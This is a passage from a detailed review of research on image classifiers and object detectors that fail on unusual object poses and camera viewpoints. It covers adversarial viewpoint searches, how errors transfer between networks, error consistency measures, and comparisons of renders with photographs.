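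Some of the resulting maps have holes. For example, Inception-v3 recognizes a chair with near certainty over a wide range of views, but its confidence drops sharply at some views within that range. A small turn of a teapot takes its confidence from 100% to almost nothing. Hamdi and Ghanem call these holes traps because tests at a few surrounding views would suggest that the whole region is safe.

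A grid soon needs too many pictures. With 180 values for each number, a grid over two numbers needs 32,400 pictures, a grid over the six numbers of a full pose needs about 34 trillion, and a grid over eight needs about $10^{18}$. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore also tried growing a box outwards from a starting view for as long as the confidence inside stayed high and steady. On average, the box covered 16.8% of the map for ResNet-50, 9.7% for VGG-11, 8.9% for AlexNet and 7.9% for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 has the lowest error of the four on ImageNet photographs, so accuracy on photographs does not predict the size of these regions.

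The ranking of the networks is less certain than the maps. The researchers kept only shapes that a ResNet recognised with a certain average confidence, which may favour ResNet-50. The method samples the confidence only at the corners of the box and, in one version, of a slightly larger box around it. It could therefore miss a trap inside the box. A network may also recognise many views outside the box that grew from one starting point, so the percentages are not accuracies.

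#### Nearly invisible changes

How often a search finds a nearby failure depends on how "nearby" is defined. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) looked for changes that a person would hardly notice. They started from 102 renders that the networks had labelled correctly with high confidence, and varied 14 parameters: three each for rotation, position and colour, and five for light. They estimated gradients by finite differences and added a penalty that grew with the change in pixel values.

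The algorithm succeeded on 14 of the 102 pictures for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34. When it could change every pixel separately, it succeeded on 99 for AlexNet and all 102 for ResNet-34. A change of pose or light alters many pixels together, so it can't place tiny changes exactly where the classifier is most sensitive to them.

These low counts are consistent with the short distances that Alcorn and colleagues found. Turning a bus by 8 degrees moves its outline and windows across many pixels, which the penalty discourages. Zeng and colleagues also started from the networks' most confident answers and had fine-tuned both networks on renders. Their search stopped after 500 steps for AlexNet and 200 for ResNet-34, so the counts are lower limits. The counts also do not isolate the effect of pose. In one of the published examples, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to a change of colour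 caused a drop of 26%.

#### Failures within the training range

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on about 500,000 renders, drawing the camera and light settings uniformly from fixed ranges. They then searched for errors within those same ranges, so no view in the search was unusual compared with the training images.

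Their search starts from a correctly labelled picture and uses an evolution strategy. It renders a batch of nearby camera or light settings, centres the next batch on those that came closest to an error, and repeats until the predicted label changes. Varying the camera produced an error in over 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. Varying the light produced an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%.

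These networks correctly classified only 58% to 82% of new pictures of the objects they had trained on, and a classifier that gets a quarter of all pictures wrong will naturally have many errors close to pictures it gets right. In an additional experiment, Madan and colleagues found such errors even in highly accurate networks, though with artificial data instead of pictures. They trained networks to tell apart points from two separate regions of a space with 20 to 500 dimensions. The networks labelled over 99% of new points correctly, yet the search found a misclassified point near virtually every correctly classified one.

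This changed only with very large training sets. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and 10 million points were not enough for 500 dimensions. Madan and colleagues conclude that most points in such spaces lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small mistake in the learned boundary leaves an error close to nearly every point. It is less clear that this explains the errors on the renders, which depend on far fewer numbers. But the renders do show that a pose can cause an error without being rare in the training data.

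Later networks still have this sensitivity, at least to 2D shifts. *Lost in Translation* (2024) describes images for which the outputs of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large pretrained image models, change after a shift too small to see, sometimes a single pixel. Such a shift doesn't reveal a new side of an object, so this is evidence about failures caused by small changes in general, not about 3D pose.

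### Regions of failing viewpoints

A single failing pose may be of little practical use, because a real camera is unlikely to reproduce the error unless nearby poses also cause it. Suppose that a classifier errs only within a window 2 degrees wide, and that a photographer aiming for the middle may be off by up to 5 degrees either way. One photograph in five will then show the error. If all six numbers that define the pose have equally narrow windows, the share falls to $0.2^6$, or about one in 16,000.

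*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searched for such regions and replaced the mesh with a neural radiance field (NeRF) so that the method would work on real objects. A NeRF is a small network trained on photographs of one object from known camera positions (100 in this case). Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense, unobstructed points. This produces a picture from a viewpoint that no photograph covered.

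ViewFool moves the camera rather than the object, which comes to nearly the same thing on a plain background. The six numbers $v$ are the camera's three angles and three shifts, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people. The method looks for a probability distribution $p$ over viewpoints that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(R(v)), y)\right] + \lambda H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log p(v)\right]$$

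In the first term, $y$ is the correct label, so the loss is high wherever the classifier has little confidence in that label, regardless of which wrong label it favors. The second term is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. For a uniform distribution over an interval, the entropy is the natural logarithm of the interval's width, so doubling the width adds about 0.69.

Without the entropy term, the best distribution would shrink to a single viewpoint, because the average loss over many viewpoints can't exceed the highest loss among them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how large a drop in average loss is acceptable for a wider range of viewpoints. At $\lambda = 0.01$, doubling the range of one viewpoint parameter offsets a drop of about 0.007 in the average loss.

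Dong and colleagues wanted broad distributions of viewpoints for reasons besides unsteady cameras. A NeRF is an imperfect copy of the object, so a single viewpoint may fool the classifier because of a flaw in the reconstruction, which is unlikely across a whole region of viewpoints. Broad distributions also reveal more about where a classifier is weak, and a search for them is less likely to get stuck in a poor local solution or exploit quirks of one network.

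ViewFool makes $p$ a bell curve for each of the six numbers, squeezed into the allowed range. A NeRF is differentiable, but computing exact gradients for a 400 by 400 picture would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. So ViewFool draws 50 viewpoints, renders them and shifts the bell curves towards those with the highest loss. It repeats this 100 times and needs only the classifier's outputs.

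#### Success on the attacked networks

The main test used 100 computer models of everyday objects and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, which labelled about 80% of ordinary views correctly. For ResNet-50, the effect of the entropy weight was as follows:

| Entropy weight $\lambda$ | Spread in yaw (standard deviation) | Viewpoints drawn from the region that fail | Objects whose central viewpoint fails |
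|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6° | 92.0% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 15.7° | 90.6% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 21.6° | 88.8% | 98% |
| 1 | 23.9° | 77.0% | 92% |

A moderate weight on the entropy term makes the region almost five times as wide in yaw and lowers the share of viewpoints that cause errors by only about three percentage points. When Dong and colleagues moved the camera away from the centre by up to 10% of each camera parameter's range, the viewpoints found with the entropy term still caused errors more often than those found without it.

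They also tested the central viewpoints on images of the original 3D models instead of the NeRF. With the entropy term ($\lambda = 0.01$), the success rate was 91% for ResNet-50 and 88% for ViT-B/16. Without it, the rates were 87% and 77%. Each percentage point is one object and they ran the experiment only once, so the four-point difference for ResNet-50 means little. The 11-point difference for ViT-B/16 is better evidence that searching for a broader range of viewpoints helps failures found on the NeRF carry over to the original object.

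ResNet-50 mislabelled 54% of random viewpoints within the same limits. This is the average-case error, while the 98% is close to a worst case for the same network, objects and range. Dong and colleagues label the 54% "random search", but it is the error rate over 100 random viewpoints per object, not the result of selecting the worst of them. Because errors were so common, selecting the worst viewpoint would probably have produced a failure for nearly every object. ViewFool's real achievement is finding regions where almost every viewpoint fails.

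Many of these failures don't require extreme views. When Dong and colleagues varied only the angles, the central viewpoint failed for 96% of the objects. It still failed for 79% when they cut each angle's range to a quarter, which limited yaw to 45 degrees either way. Another version of the search allowed only changes equivalent to rotating, shifting, enlarging or cropping a flat picture. It produced errors for 85% of the objects, so most could be misclassified without showing the classifier a new side. The 79% and 85% figures include objects that ResNet-50 might have mislabelled anyway, because it gets about 20% of ordinary views wrong.

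#### Eight real objects

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, built a NeRF of each and ran the search against ResNet-50. No one can hold a phone so that it exactly matches the six numbers that define a viewpoint, so they filmed each object from around the central viewpoint and tested 100 frames of the video. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one of two warplanes. It misclassified 99% of the frames for a French loaf, 95% for a pineapple and 81% for the other warplane. It labelled the school bus "harmonica" in both the render and the published video frames.

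The eighth object was an orange, and none of its frames failed. It looks much the same from every side, like the soccer balls that Inception-v3 recognised well.

The search is slow. On a single graphics card of the time, training the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object, and finding the distribution of viewpoints took another 4.5. The second step must be repeated for each new classifier. Dong and colleagues therefore saved the images they had found for ResNet-50 as a fixed test set, ImageNet-V, expecting that viewpoints that cause errors in one network would also cause errors in others.

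## How far the errors transfer to other classifiers and to detectors

Errors transfer when a second model also fails on images that a first model got wrong. Researchers usually report transfer as the second model's percentage error rate on those images.

A high transfer rate can have two causes. The models may share a specific weakness, so that the same poses mislead both, or the second model may fail on nearly every pose, in which case it would do just as badly on poses picked at random. For example, if two people who know no Finnish each get 97% of the answers wrong on a Finnish spelling test, each will fail about 97% of the questions the other failed, even though they share no particular misconception.

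Only the part of the transfer rate that exceeds the base rate is evidence of a shared weakness. The base rate is the second model's error rate on poses chosen without regard to whether the first model fails on them.

### AlexNet and ResNet-50

For each of their 30 objects, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. They then tested AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015) on the images, both trained on the same ImageNet photographs as Inception-v3. The median error rate over the objects was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

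The same paper reports a base rate for AlexNet in an experiment on training. The researchers gave AlexNet a million random poses of each object, regardless of how Inception-v3 had classified them, and the median error rate was 99.67%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the median was 99.81%. Choosing the poses that had fooled Inception-v3 therefore raised AlexNet's error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. AlexNet recognised one or two of the 1,350 pictures of a typical object, compared with the four or five expected from the base rate.

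The result could hardly have been different. Let $a$ be the share of all poses that the first model gets wrong, $b$ the share that the second gets wrong, and $t$ the transfer rate. The poses that both get wrong make up $at$ of the total. Any other errors of the second model must fall among the $1-a$ that the first model got right, so $b$ can't exceed $at + (1-a)$, and

$$t \ge \frac{b - (1-a)}{a}$$

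With Inception-v3's median error rate of 96.91% for $a$ and AlexNet's 99.67% for $b$, the lower limit for $t$ is 99.66%. Even if the two networks had overlapped as little as arithmetic allows, over 99.6% of Inception-v3's errors would have transferred. (The calculation uses medians, so it describes a typical object, and it covers all of Inception-v3's errors rather than only the confident ones.)

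AlexNet labels only 0.33% of random poses correctly, compared with 3.09% for Inception-v3, so it can recognise at most about 11% of the poses that Inception-v3 gets right. The 99.9% transfer rate to AlexNet therefore mostly reflects AlexNet's failure on almost all poses in this space.

ResNet-50 is harder to judge because Alcorn and colleagues did not publish its error rate on random poses. That rate may be close to Inception-v3's 97%, since the two networks have similar accuracy on photographs. If so, ResNet-50's 99.4% error rate on the selected poses would mean that it recognised 0.6% of them, a fifth of the 3% it recognises among random poses. That would be real evidence that the same poses are hard for both networks, but ResNet-50's 97% base rate is a guess.

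#### Matching wrong labels

Alcorn and colleagues also counted how often the second network gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3. The labels matched in 10.1% of AlexNet's errors and 27.7% of ResNet-50's. These matches are better evidence of a shared weakness than the transfer rates are, because a network that fails on every image will misclassify all the images that Inception-v3 does, but will give the same wrong label out of 999 only by chance.

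Some matches will still occur by chance. If the first network gives wrong label $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its errors on an object, and the second in a share $q_i$, then unrelated errors match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

If both networks spread their errors evenly over the 240 confident wrong labels that Inception-v3 gave a typical object, their labels would match by chance in 0.4% of errors. Chance matches are more common when networks give some labels more often than others. If both called a distant jeep "safety pin" in 32% of their errors, regardless of how it was turned, that label alone would produce a 10% match rate. For a single label to produce a 27.7% match rate in this way, both networks would have to give it in more than half of their errors.

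Favourite labels for each object could therefore explain much of AlexNet's figure, though probably not all of ResNet-50's. Alcorn and colleagues did not report how often the labels would match by chance. One could measure this by comparing Inception-v3's label for each picture with the other network's label for a different picture of the same object. If the match rate stayed at 10%, the two networks would share only a tendency to give that object certain labels, and if it fell to 1%, they would be responding to the same features of particular poses.

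The same caution applies to errors that recur from one object to another. Alcorn and colleagues mapped errors by pitch and roll and found that in 83% of poses, Inception-v3 misclassified all 15 four-wheeled vehicles. The median error rate for vehicles in their main experiment was about 98%, and at that rate, independent errors would affect all 15 vehicles in 73% of poses. But the vehicles in the maps were centred and close to the camera, where the network does better, so the chance level is probably below 73% and the overlap is probably greater than chance.

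### From a classifier to YOLOv3

Transfer to the detector YOLOv3 would be more surprising, because it does a different task from a classifier and was trained on different photographs. Alcorn and colleagues first mapped the ImageNet labels to broader MS COCO labels, such as "beach wagon" to "car". They then ran YOLOv3 on 36 ordinary views of each object and kept only the objects it got right in more than 70% of views. YOLOv3 was right on 93.8% of the ordinary views of the 13 remaining objects.

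They contrast this with the 83.2% that Inception-v3 scored on ordinary views and describe YOLOv3 as substantially more accurate. The comparison favours YOLOv3, because its figure covers only the 13 objects it had already recognised well, while Inception-v3's covers all 30. Traffic lights, parking meters, backpacks and cell phones have MS COCO labels and are among the 30 objects but not the 13, so YOLOv3 presumably did badly on them even in ordinary views. YOLOv3 also had easier labels, since "car" is correct for both a beach wagon and a police van.

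The transfer test ran YOLOv3 on two groups of random poses. YOLOv3 was correct on 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9 (30 per object), and on 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong (1,350 per object). The paper's abstract reports the remaining 75.5% as the rate of transfer to the detector.

| Object (MS COCO label) | YOLOv3 correct on ordinary views | Correct on poses Inception-v3 got right | Correct on poses Inception-v3 got wrong |
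|---|---|---|---|
| School bus (bus) | 100% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Moving van (truck) | 100% | 80% | 1.1% |
| Trailer truck (truck) | 100% | 73% | 1.9% |
| Police van (car) | 100% | 83% | 4.1% |
| Tiger cat (cat) | 72% | 83% | 13.4% |
| Park bench (bench) | 86% | 73% | 15.6% |
| Beach wagon (car) | 94% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Street sign (stop sign) | 86% | 87% | 25.0% |
| Motor scooter (motorcycle) | 100% | 60% | 28.4% |
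| German shepherd (dog) | 89% | 93% | 30.1% |
| Bald eagle (bird) | 94% | 80% | 44.2% |
| Umbrella (umbrella) | 97% | 83% | 67.2% |
| Jeans (person) | 100% | 97% | 69.9% |

YOLOv3's 75.5% error rate is a mean across objects, and the rate varied widely between them. Of the 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had got wrong, YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 4 and the jeans in 943. On the six road vehicles alone, its error rate was 91%. The figures for AlexNet and ResNet-50 are medians, so the comparable figure for YOLOv3 is its median, 82.8%.

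MS COCO has no label for trousers, so Alcorn and colleagues counted "person" as the right answer for an unworn pair of jeans, though one could equally call that an error. Without the jeans, the mean error rate rises to 79%.

#### How the researchers scored the detector

Alcorn and colleagues scored labels and not boxes: a picture counted as a success if YOLOv3 found exactly one object in it and gave that object the right label. (Elsewhere they define accuracy as correct labels divided by boxes returned, which would leave out pictures without a box. The published counts are out of 36, 30 and 1,350 pictures, which fits the first definition.)

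A failure could therefore be a missing box or a wrong label, and the paper does not separate the two. A self-driving car can still brake for an overturned truck that the detector labels "train", but if the detector returns no box, a car that relies on it alone has no obstacle to brake for.

The detector results also lack a count of matching wrong labels, which was the most useful kind of evidence for ResNet-50. Alcorn and colleagues explain that too few of the 80 MS COCO labels have counterparts among the 1,000 ImageNet labels for this comparison.

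#### The base rate for YOLOv3

The paper gives no base rate for YOLOv3, but its other figures allow an estimate. For each object, one weights YOLOv3's accuracy on the two groups by how often Inception-v3 was right or wrong on random poses. Inception-v3 recognised 3.48% of the random poses of the school bus, so YOLOv3's estimated accuracy on random poses of the bus is

$$0.0348 \times 60\% + 0.9652 \times 0.3\% \approx 2.4\%$$

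Averaged over the 13 objects, YOLOv3's estimated accuracy is about 29%, so its base error rate is about 71%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that YOLOv3 does equally well on poses that Inception-v3 labelled with less confidence. Still, it suggests that selecting poses that Inception-v3 got wrong raised YOLOv3's error rate by only about four percentage points.

Yet YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong and on 19% of those it got right. Both comparisons are correct, because when the first model fails on nearly all poses, the second model's error rate on those failures must be close to its error rate on all poses. The few poses that the first model gets right are therefore the most informative. Alcorn and colleagues included those poses for YOLOv3 but not for AlexNet or ResNet-50, so the YOLOv3 test provides the clearest evidence that errors coincide, even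 though it had the lowest transfer rate.

The overlap is strong for the school bus. By the same weighting, Inception-v3 recognises the bus in nearly nine in ten of the random poses in which YOLOv3 does. The 60% in this calculation comes from 30 pictures and has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%, but the conclusion would hold at either end of that range.

It is less clear that rotation causes the overlap. The poses that Inception-v3 recognises are mostly near the camera, so the bus probably looks larger, and is therefore easier to recognise, in those pictures than in the misclassified ones. A fairer test would compare the two groups at equal distances, with the whole object in view.

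### Error consistency

When two models have different error rates, the transfer rate between them depends on which model the errors are taken from. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a symmetrical measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models agree on the same images with how often they would agree by chance. Two models agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong labels differ.

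If the models' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ beyond this, as a share of the most that could be added. Statisticians know the formula as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the models always succeed and fail together, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means that one model tends to succeed where the other fails.

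Suppose that two models each label 134 of 200 images correctly, or 67%. They agree on 150 of the images, or 75%: both are right on 109 and both are wrong on 41. On 25 images only the first is right, and on another 25 only the second. Chance agreement is $0.67^2 + 0.33^2 = 0.558$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.558}{1 - 0.558} \approx 0.43$$

The first model makes 66 errors and the second repeats 41 of them, a transfer rate of 62% against a base rate of 33%. The transfer rate is 29 points above the base rate, out of a possible 67, which again gives 0.43. When two models have equal error rates, kappa always equals this fraction.

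A difference in accuracy between two models limits how high their kappa can be. Inception-v3 recognises 3.09% of the random poses of a typical object and AlexNet 0.33%, so they must disagree on at least 2.76% of the poses and can agree on at most 97.2%. Chance alone would produce 96.6% agreement, so kappa can't exceed about 0.19, even if AlexNet succeeds only where Inception-v3 does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise using images on which neither model is perfect or at chance level.

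They applied the measure to 16 networks trained on ImageNet, using line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were highly consistent with one another, regardless of architecture. These images didn't test pose, but the results show that ImageNet networks can share errors at accuracies where the base rate doesn't fully explain the overlap, such as the 54% average on the silhouettes.

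A high kappa can have different causes. Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.23 between networks, hardly above the 0.22 between two monkeys, and attributes very high values between networks to biases in their decisions. For example, two networks that both answer "truck" whenever they are unsure will get every difficult truck right and every difficult bus wrong. Their kappa will be high even if they have picked up nothing in common from the images.

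### Poses on which a strong network fails

The base rate matters less when the first model errs on only a few poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, started with a large version of EfficientNet that misclassifies about 14.5% of random poses of objects like theirs. They rendered each of 51 objects in 180 random rotations. For each object, they chose one rotated pose that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and one that it had labelled wrongly. EfficientNet had made no errors on six of the objects, so they chose only 45 wrongly labelled poses.

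Five other networks (SWAG, BEiT, ConvNext, SWIN and ViT), which differ in architecture and training, classified the same pictures by picking between the correct label and one wrong label. For the poses that EfficientNet had misclassified, the wrong label was the one EfficientNet had given. For the other poses, it was usually EfficientNet's second-ranked label.

In this two-choice test, the five networks on average chose correctly for 80.0% of the poses that EfficientNet had got right and 54.2% of those it had got wrong. Guessing would give 50%, which is within the margin of error of the second figure. All five recognised the upright objects almost perfectly, so they didn't fail because the objects were unfamiliar. Weighting the two groups by EfficientNet's 14.5% error rate gives the five networks an overall error rate of roughly 24%, compared with 46% on the poses EfficientNet got wrong.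 This difference is much better evidence of a shared weakness than a rise from 99.67% to 99.9%.

However, the two groups differ in their answer options as well as in the difficulty of the pose. A wrong label that EfficientNet ranked above the correct one is likely to be more plausible than one it ranked second to the correct one. Some of the drop may therefore come from the options rather than the pose. That would still be transfer, but of the kind shown by matching wrong labels, where the pose leads several networks to mistake the object for the same thing.

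Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Between the two groups, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points for the five vision networks. It fell by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 for GPT-4o and 17 for GPT-4-vision-preview, so EfficientNet's errors transferred to these models too. The drop was less than 5 points for three others. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised nearly all the rotated objects, while Claude 3 Opus scored 46% on rotated objects overall, which left little room for a drop. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

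### ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V, a dataset they built from viewpoints that make ResNet-50 fail. It contains 10,000 renders on a white background, 100 for each of 100 objects. For comparison, they rendered another 10,000 images of the same objects from ordinary viewpoints.

Most of the classifiers labelled 70% to 80% of the ordinary views correctly, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The most accurate, at 49.85%, was a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Swin-L, another transformer, came second at 47.40%. (A transformer divides the image into patches and relates the patches to one another, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the image.) Larger models tended to be more accurate than smaller ones of the same family. Training on distorted or adversarially altered images, which helps against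 blur and pixel noise, did not produce good results on ImageNet-V.

#### Two steps in the drop

Comparing error rates on the views found by the search with those on ordinary views overstates how much the errors transfer, because the found views are both unusual and selected for ResNet-50's failures. These two effects can be separated for ResNet-50 itself. Its error rate was 19% on ordinary views, 54% on random viewpoints, and 89% in the regions that the search found, so half of the rise occurred before any selection.

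For other networks, only the second step is transfer. Dong and colleagues give error rates on selected viewpoints for nine of them, with one set of viewpoints found on ResNet-50 and another on the transformer ViT-B/16:

| Network tested | Error rate on viewpoints found for ResNet-50 | Error rate on viewpoints found for ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B | 90.4% | 85.7% |
| VGG-16 | 86.5% | 82.8% |
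| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.6% | 74.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 82.0% | 79.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| DeiT-B | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Swin-B | 59.6% | 59.0% |

None of the nine models has a published base rate for random viewpoints. Base rates are available only for ResNet-50 (54%) and ViT-B/16 (48%). If Inception-v3's base rate is similar to ResNet-50's, its 82% is about 28 points higher, a substantial effect. If Swin-B's is similar to ViT-B/16's, its 60% is only about 12 points higher.

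The networks rank in nearly the same order in both columns. Mixer-B and VGG-16 have the most errors and DeiT-B and Swin-B the fewest, whichever network the search attacked. Viewpoints found on ViT-B/16 fool DeiT-B and Swin-B least often, even though both are also transformers. Mixer-B fails slightly more often than ResNet-50 does on the viewpoints chosen against ResNet-50. A network's general ability to handle unusual viewpoints therefore seems to matter more than its resemblance to the network under attack.

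Transformers come out ahead in the ranking of the 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V, and not only because the search targeted a convolutional network. Swin-B and DeiT-B keep their lead on the viewpoints found for ViT-B/16, and ViT-B/16 makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 on random viewpoints.

Dong and colleagues say their viewpoints transfer better between networks because of the entropy term, which makes the search look for broad regions. Their results support this for viewpoints found on ResNet-50, where the error rate rose on all nine networks when the term was included, by 3.7 points on average. For viewpoints found on ViT-B/16, it rose on six networks and fell on three, with an average increase of 0.5 points. They ran each search once, so the ViT-B/16 result is compatible with the term having no effect.

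Small differences between scores on ImageNet-V deserve little weight because its 10,000 pictures show only 100 objects, including four studio couches and three street signs, and none of the animals that fill much of ImageNet. The classifiers tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the finding that none reached 50% does not cover newer ones.

### Tests designed for detectors

The YOLOv3 test reused pictures chosen because a classifier got them wrong. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) searched directly for settings that made the detector fail. They placed one object at a time in a 3D city scene and varied eight settings, including the camera's viewpoint. They used 100 shapes from 12 classes, including buses, cars, trucks and chairs. Each render used a random shape from the class under test, so the settings they looked for had to cause errors across the class and not just for one shape.

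The search starts with random settings, renders the scene and records how well YOLOv3 detects the object. It keeps the settings with the lowest scores and uses them to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates new settings and the other is trained to distinguish them from those the search kept. After training, the first network can generate any number of settings that resemble the low-scoring ones. Hamdi and colleagues measure success by the share of these on which the detector fails, and they report that the method finds settings that fool YOLOv3 consistently.

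Like ViewFool, this method produces a distribution of failures instead of a single example. It changes several settings together, so a failure may depend on a combination of viewpoint and light rather than on pose alone. It also doesn't measure transfer, because the researchers score the same detector they attack.

*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses photographs instead of rendered images. The benchmark covers ten categories, such as buses, cars, chairs and sofas, and groups its test images by the single way they differ from the training images: pose, shape, texture, surroundings, weather or occlusion. Annotators drew a box around each object and fitted a 3D model to it, so researchers can score detectors on how well their boxes fit as well as on their labels.

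The pose group has 1,426 objects, ranging from 41 dining tables to 242 cars. Zhao and colleagues used the pose annotations to restrict the training images so that no pose in the test group occurs in training, and they added photographs from the internet. They did not use any model's errors to choose the pose images, so the error rate on them is a base rate and needs no correction. But the benchmark measures how well models handle poses that the researchers deliberately withheld, and many of these may be ordinary, such as an upright car seen from a side that the training images left out. A detector trained on the full range of street photographs might detect objects in these poses without difficulty.

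Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers on any of the tasks they tested. This conflicts with results on ImageNet-V, where transformers do better, but the two benchmarks differ in almost every other way. Zhao and colleagues used photographs, withheld poses and six kinds of change, while ImageNet-V uses renders from adversarial viewpoints and varies only the viewpoint. Some of Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that networks with a built-in 3D representation of objects cope better with new poses and shapes.

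They also found that the damage from a given kind of change depends on the task, because classification, detection and pose estimation rely on different visual cues. An error rate measured on a classifier is therefore a poor substitute for testing the detector itself. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, so its 75.5% figure may not hold for YOLO26 or for detectors that accept any label typed in as text.

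## Renders compared with photographs, and the effect of background

Most of the errors described so far occurred on computer-generated pictures, so the cause could be the artificial image and not the pose. The simplest form of this objection fails, because the same renderers also produced the upright objects, which the networks recognised well. All 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested scored higher on renders within 10 degrees of upright than on ImageNet photographs. (This is partly by design, since they kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised in at least 90% of such renders.)

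However, a render may have flaws that show only in unusual poses. For example, the maker of a 3D bus may have put little work into its underside. In-plane rotation helps test whether such flaws cause the errors, because it turns the object without bringing new faces into view. Abbas and Deny found that every network had trouble with in-plane rotation, and most had only slightly less trouble with it than with out-of-plane rotation. Badly modelled undersides can't explain that, but they may still add to the errors in other poses, so photographs are needed as well.

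### Photographs matched with renders

Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of photographs and renders to compare the two. For each pair, they took a photograph from the internet, used software to replace the object with plausible background, and put a render of a matching object in its place, adjusting the pose by hand. They judged that most of the renders could pass for photographs when seen alone, but they report no panel of judges and no pass rate.

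For 56 of the pairs, the researchers also compared Inception-v3's top labels for the photograph and the render. They used 17 extra objects for these pairs, instead of the 30 in the main experiment, because they could find photographs of the exact real counterparts, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupé. The labels matched in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.4%). Because there are so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 59% to 82%.

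Sixteen disagreements are a lot for pictures meant to show the same thing, but rendering may not have caused them all. The poses match only approximately, and a shift of a few pixels can change a label. Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure how often Inception-v3 gives the same label to two real photographs of one car, taken a step apart, which would be a useful comparison. On the other hand, both pictures in a pair share a background, which could make the labels agree even if the network responded differently to the objects. The 40 matches also include any pairs in which both labels were wrong.

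The 56 renders came from the slower, differentiable renderer, while the 97% figure is based on images from a different one. The photographs presumably show most of the cars on their wheels, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the renders are realistic in unusual poses.

### Photographs that had already failed

To cover unusual poses, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 objects, and made a matching render for each. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked out-of-distribution, but it recognised about 45% of those matched to photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. The paper doesn't give the criterion for this split or the size of the two groups. With at most 150 photographs, 98.3% must mean that the network recognised one render out of about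 59 or two out of about 118.

The 98.3% agreement between photographs and renders was measured only on photographs that the network had failed to recognise, so it doesn't show how often the network fails on photographs of unusual poses. If the network had recognised 900 out of 1,000 internet photographs of objects in unusual poses, the researchers would have drawn their examples from the other 100 and could still have arrived at 98.3%. The figure is also close to the 97% error rate on random poses, so most of these renders might have failed regardless of how the network classified the photographs.

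The test shows that failing poses occur in real photographs. The most persuasive pairs are those where the photograph and the render received the same wrong label. Inception-v3 labelled both images of one street sign "spatula" and both images of one tow truck "lawn mower".

The 45% suggests that the renders were easier to recognise than the photographs, but selection also contributed to the figure. The network had failed on every photograph, so its accuracy on the renders could only be the same or higher, and the researchers had chosen 3D models that it recognised with high confidence. A fair comparison would also include photographs that the network classified correctly and count how many of their renders it misclassified. Still, if rendering were a major cause of errors, replacing a real object with a render should seldom have corrected an error.

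A more informative test would be to photograph a real object in a pose that fails as a render. Dong and colleagues came close to this with eight real objects, seven of which failed in at least 81% of the video frames.

Alcorn and colleagues also filmed four real objects from strange angles: a cell phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. Inception-v3 recognised all four in ordinary views but confidently mislabelled them in some frames with unusual views. Each video showed the same real object throughout, so neither rendering nor an odd specimen can explain the change. But the researchers picked out the failing frames and did not report how many others the network got right. All but the jeans are among the five objects that Inception-v3 recognised most often when rendered, so the failures on real objects aren't limited to those that did worst in the main experiment. None of the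 four is a vehicle.

### ObjectNet

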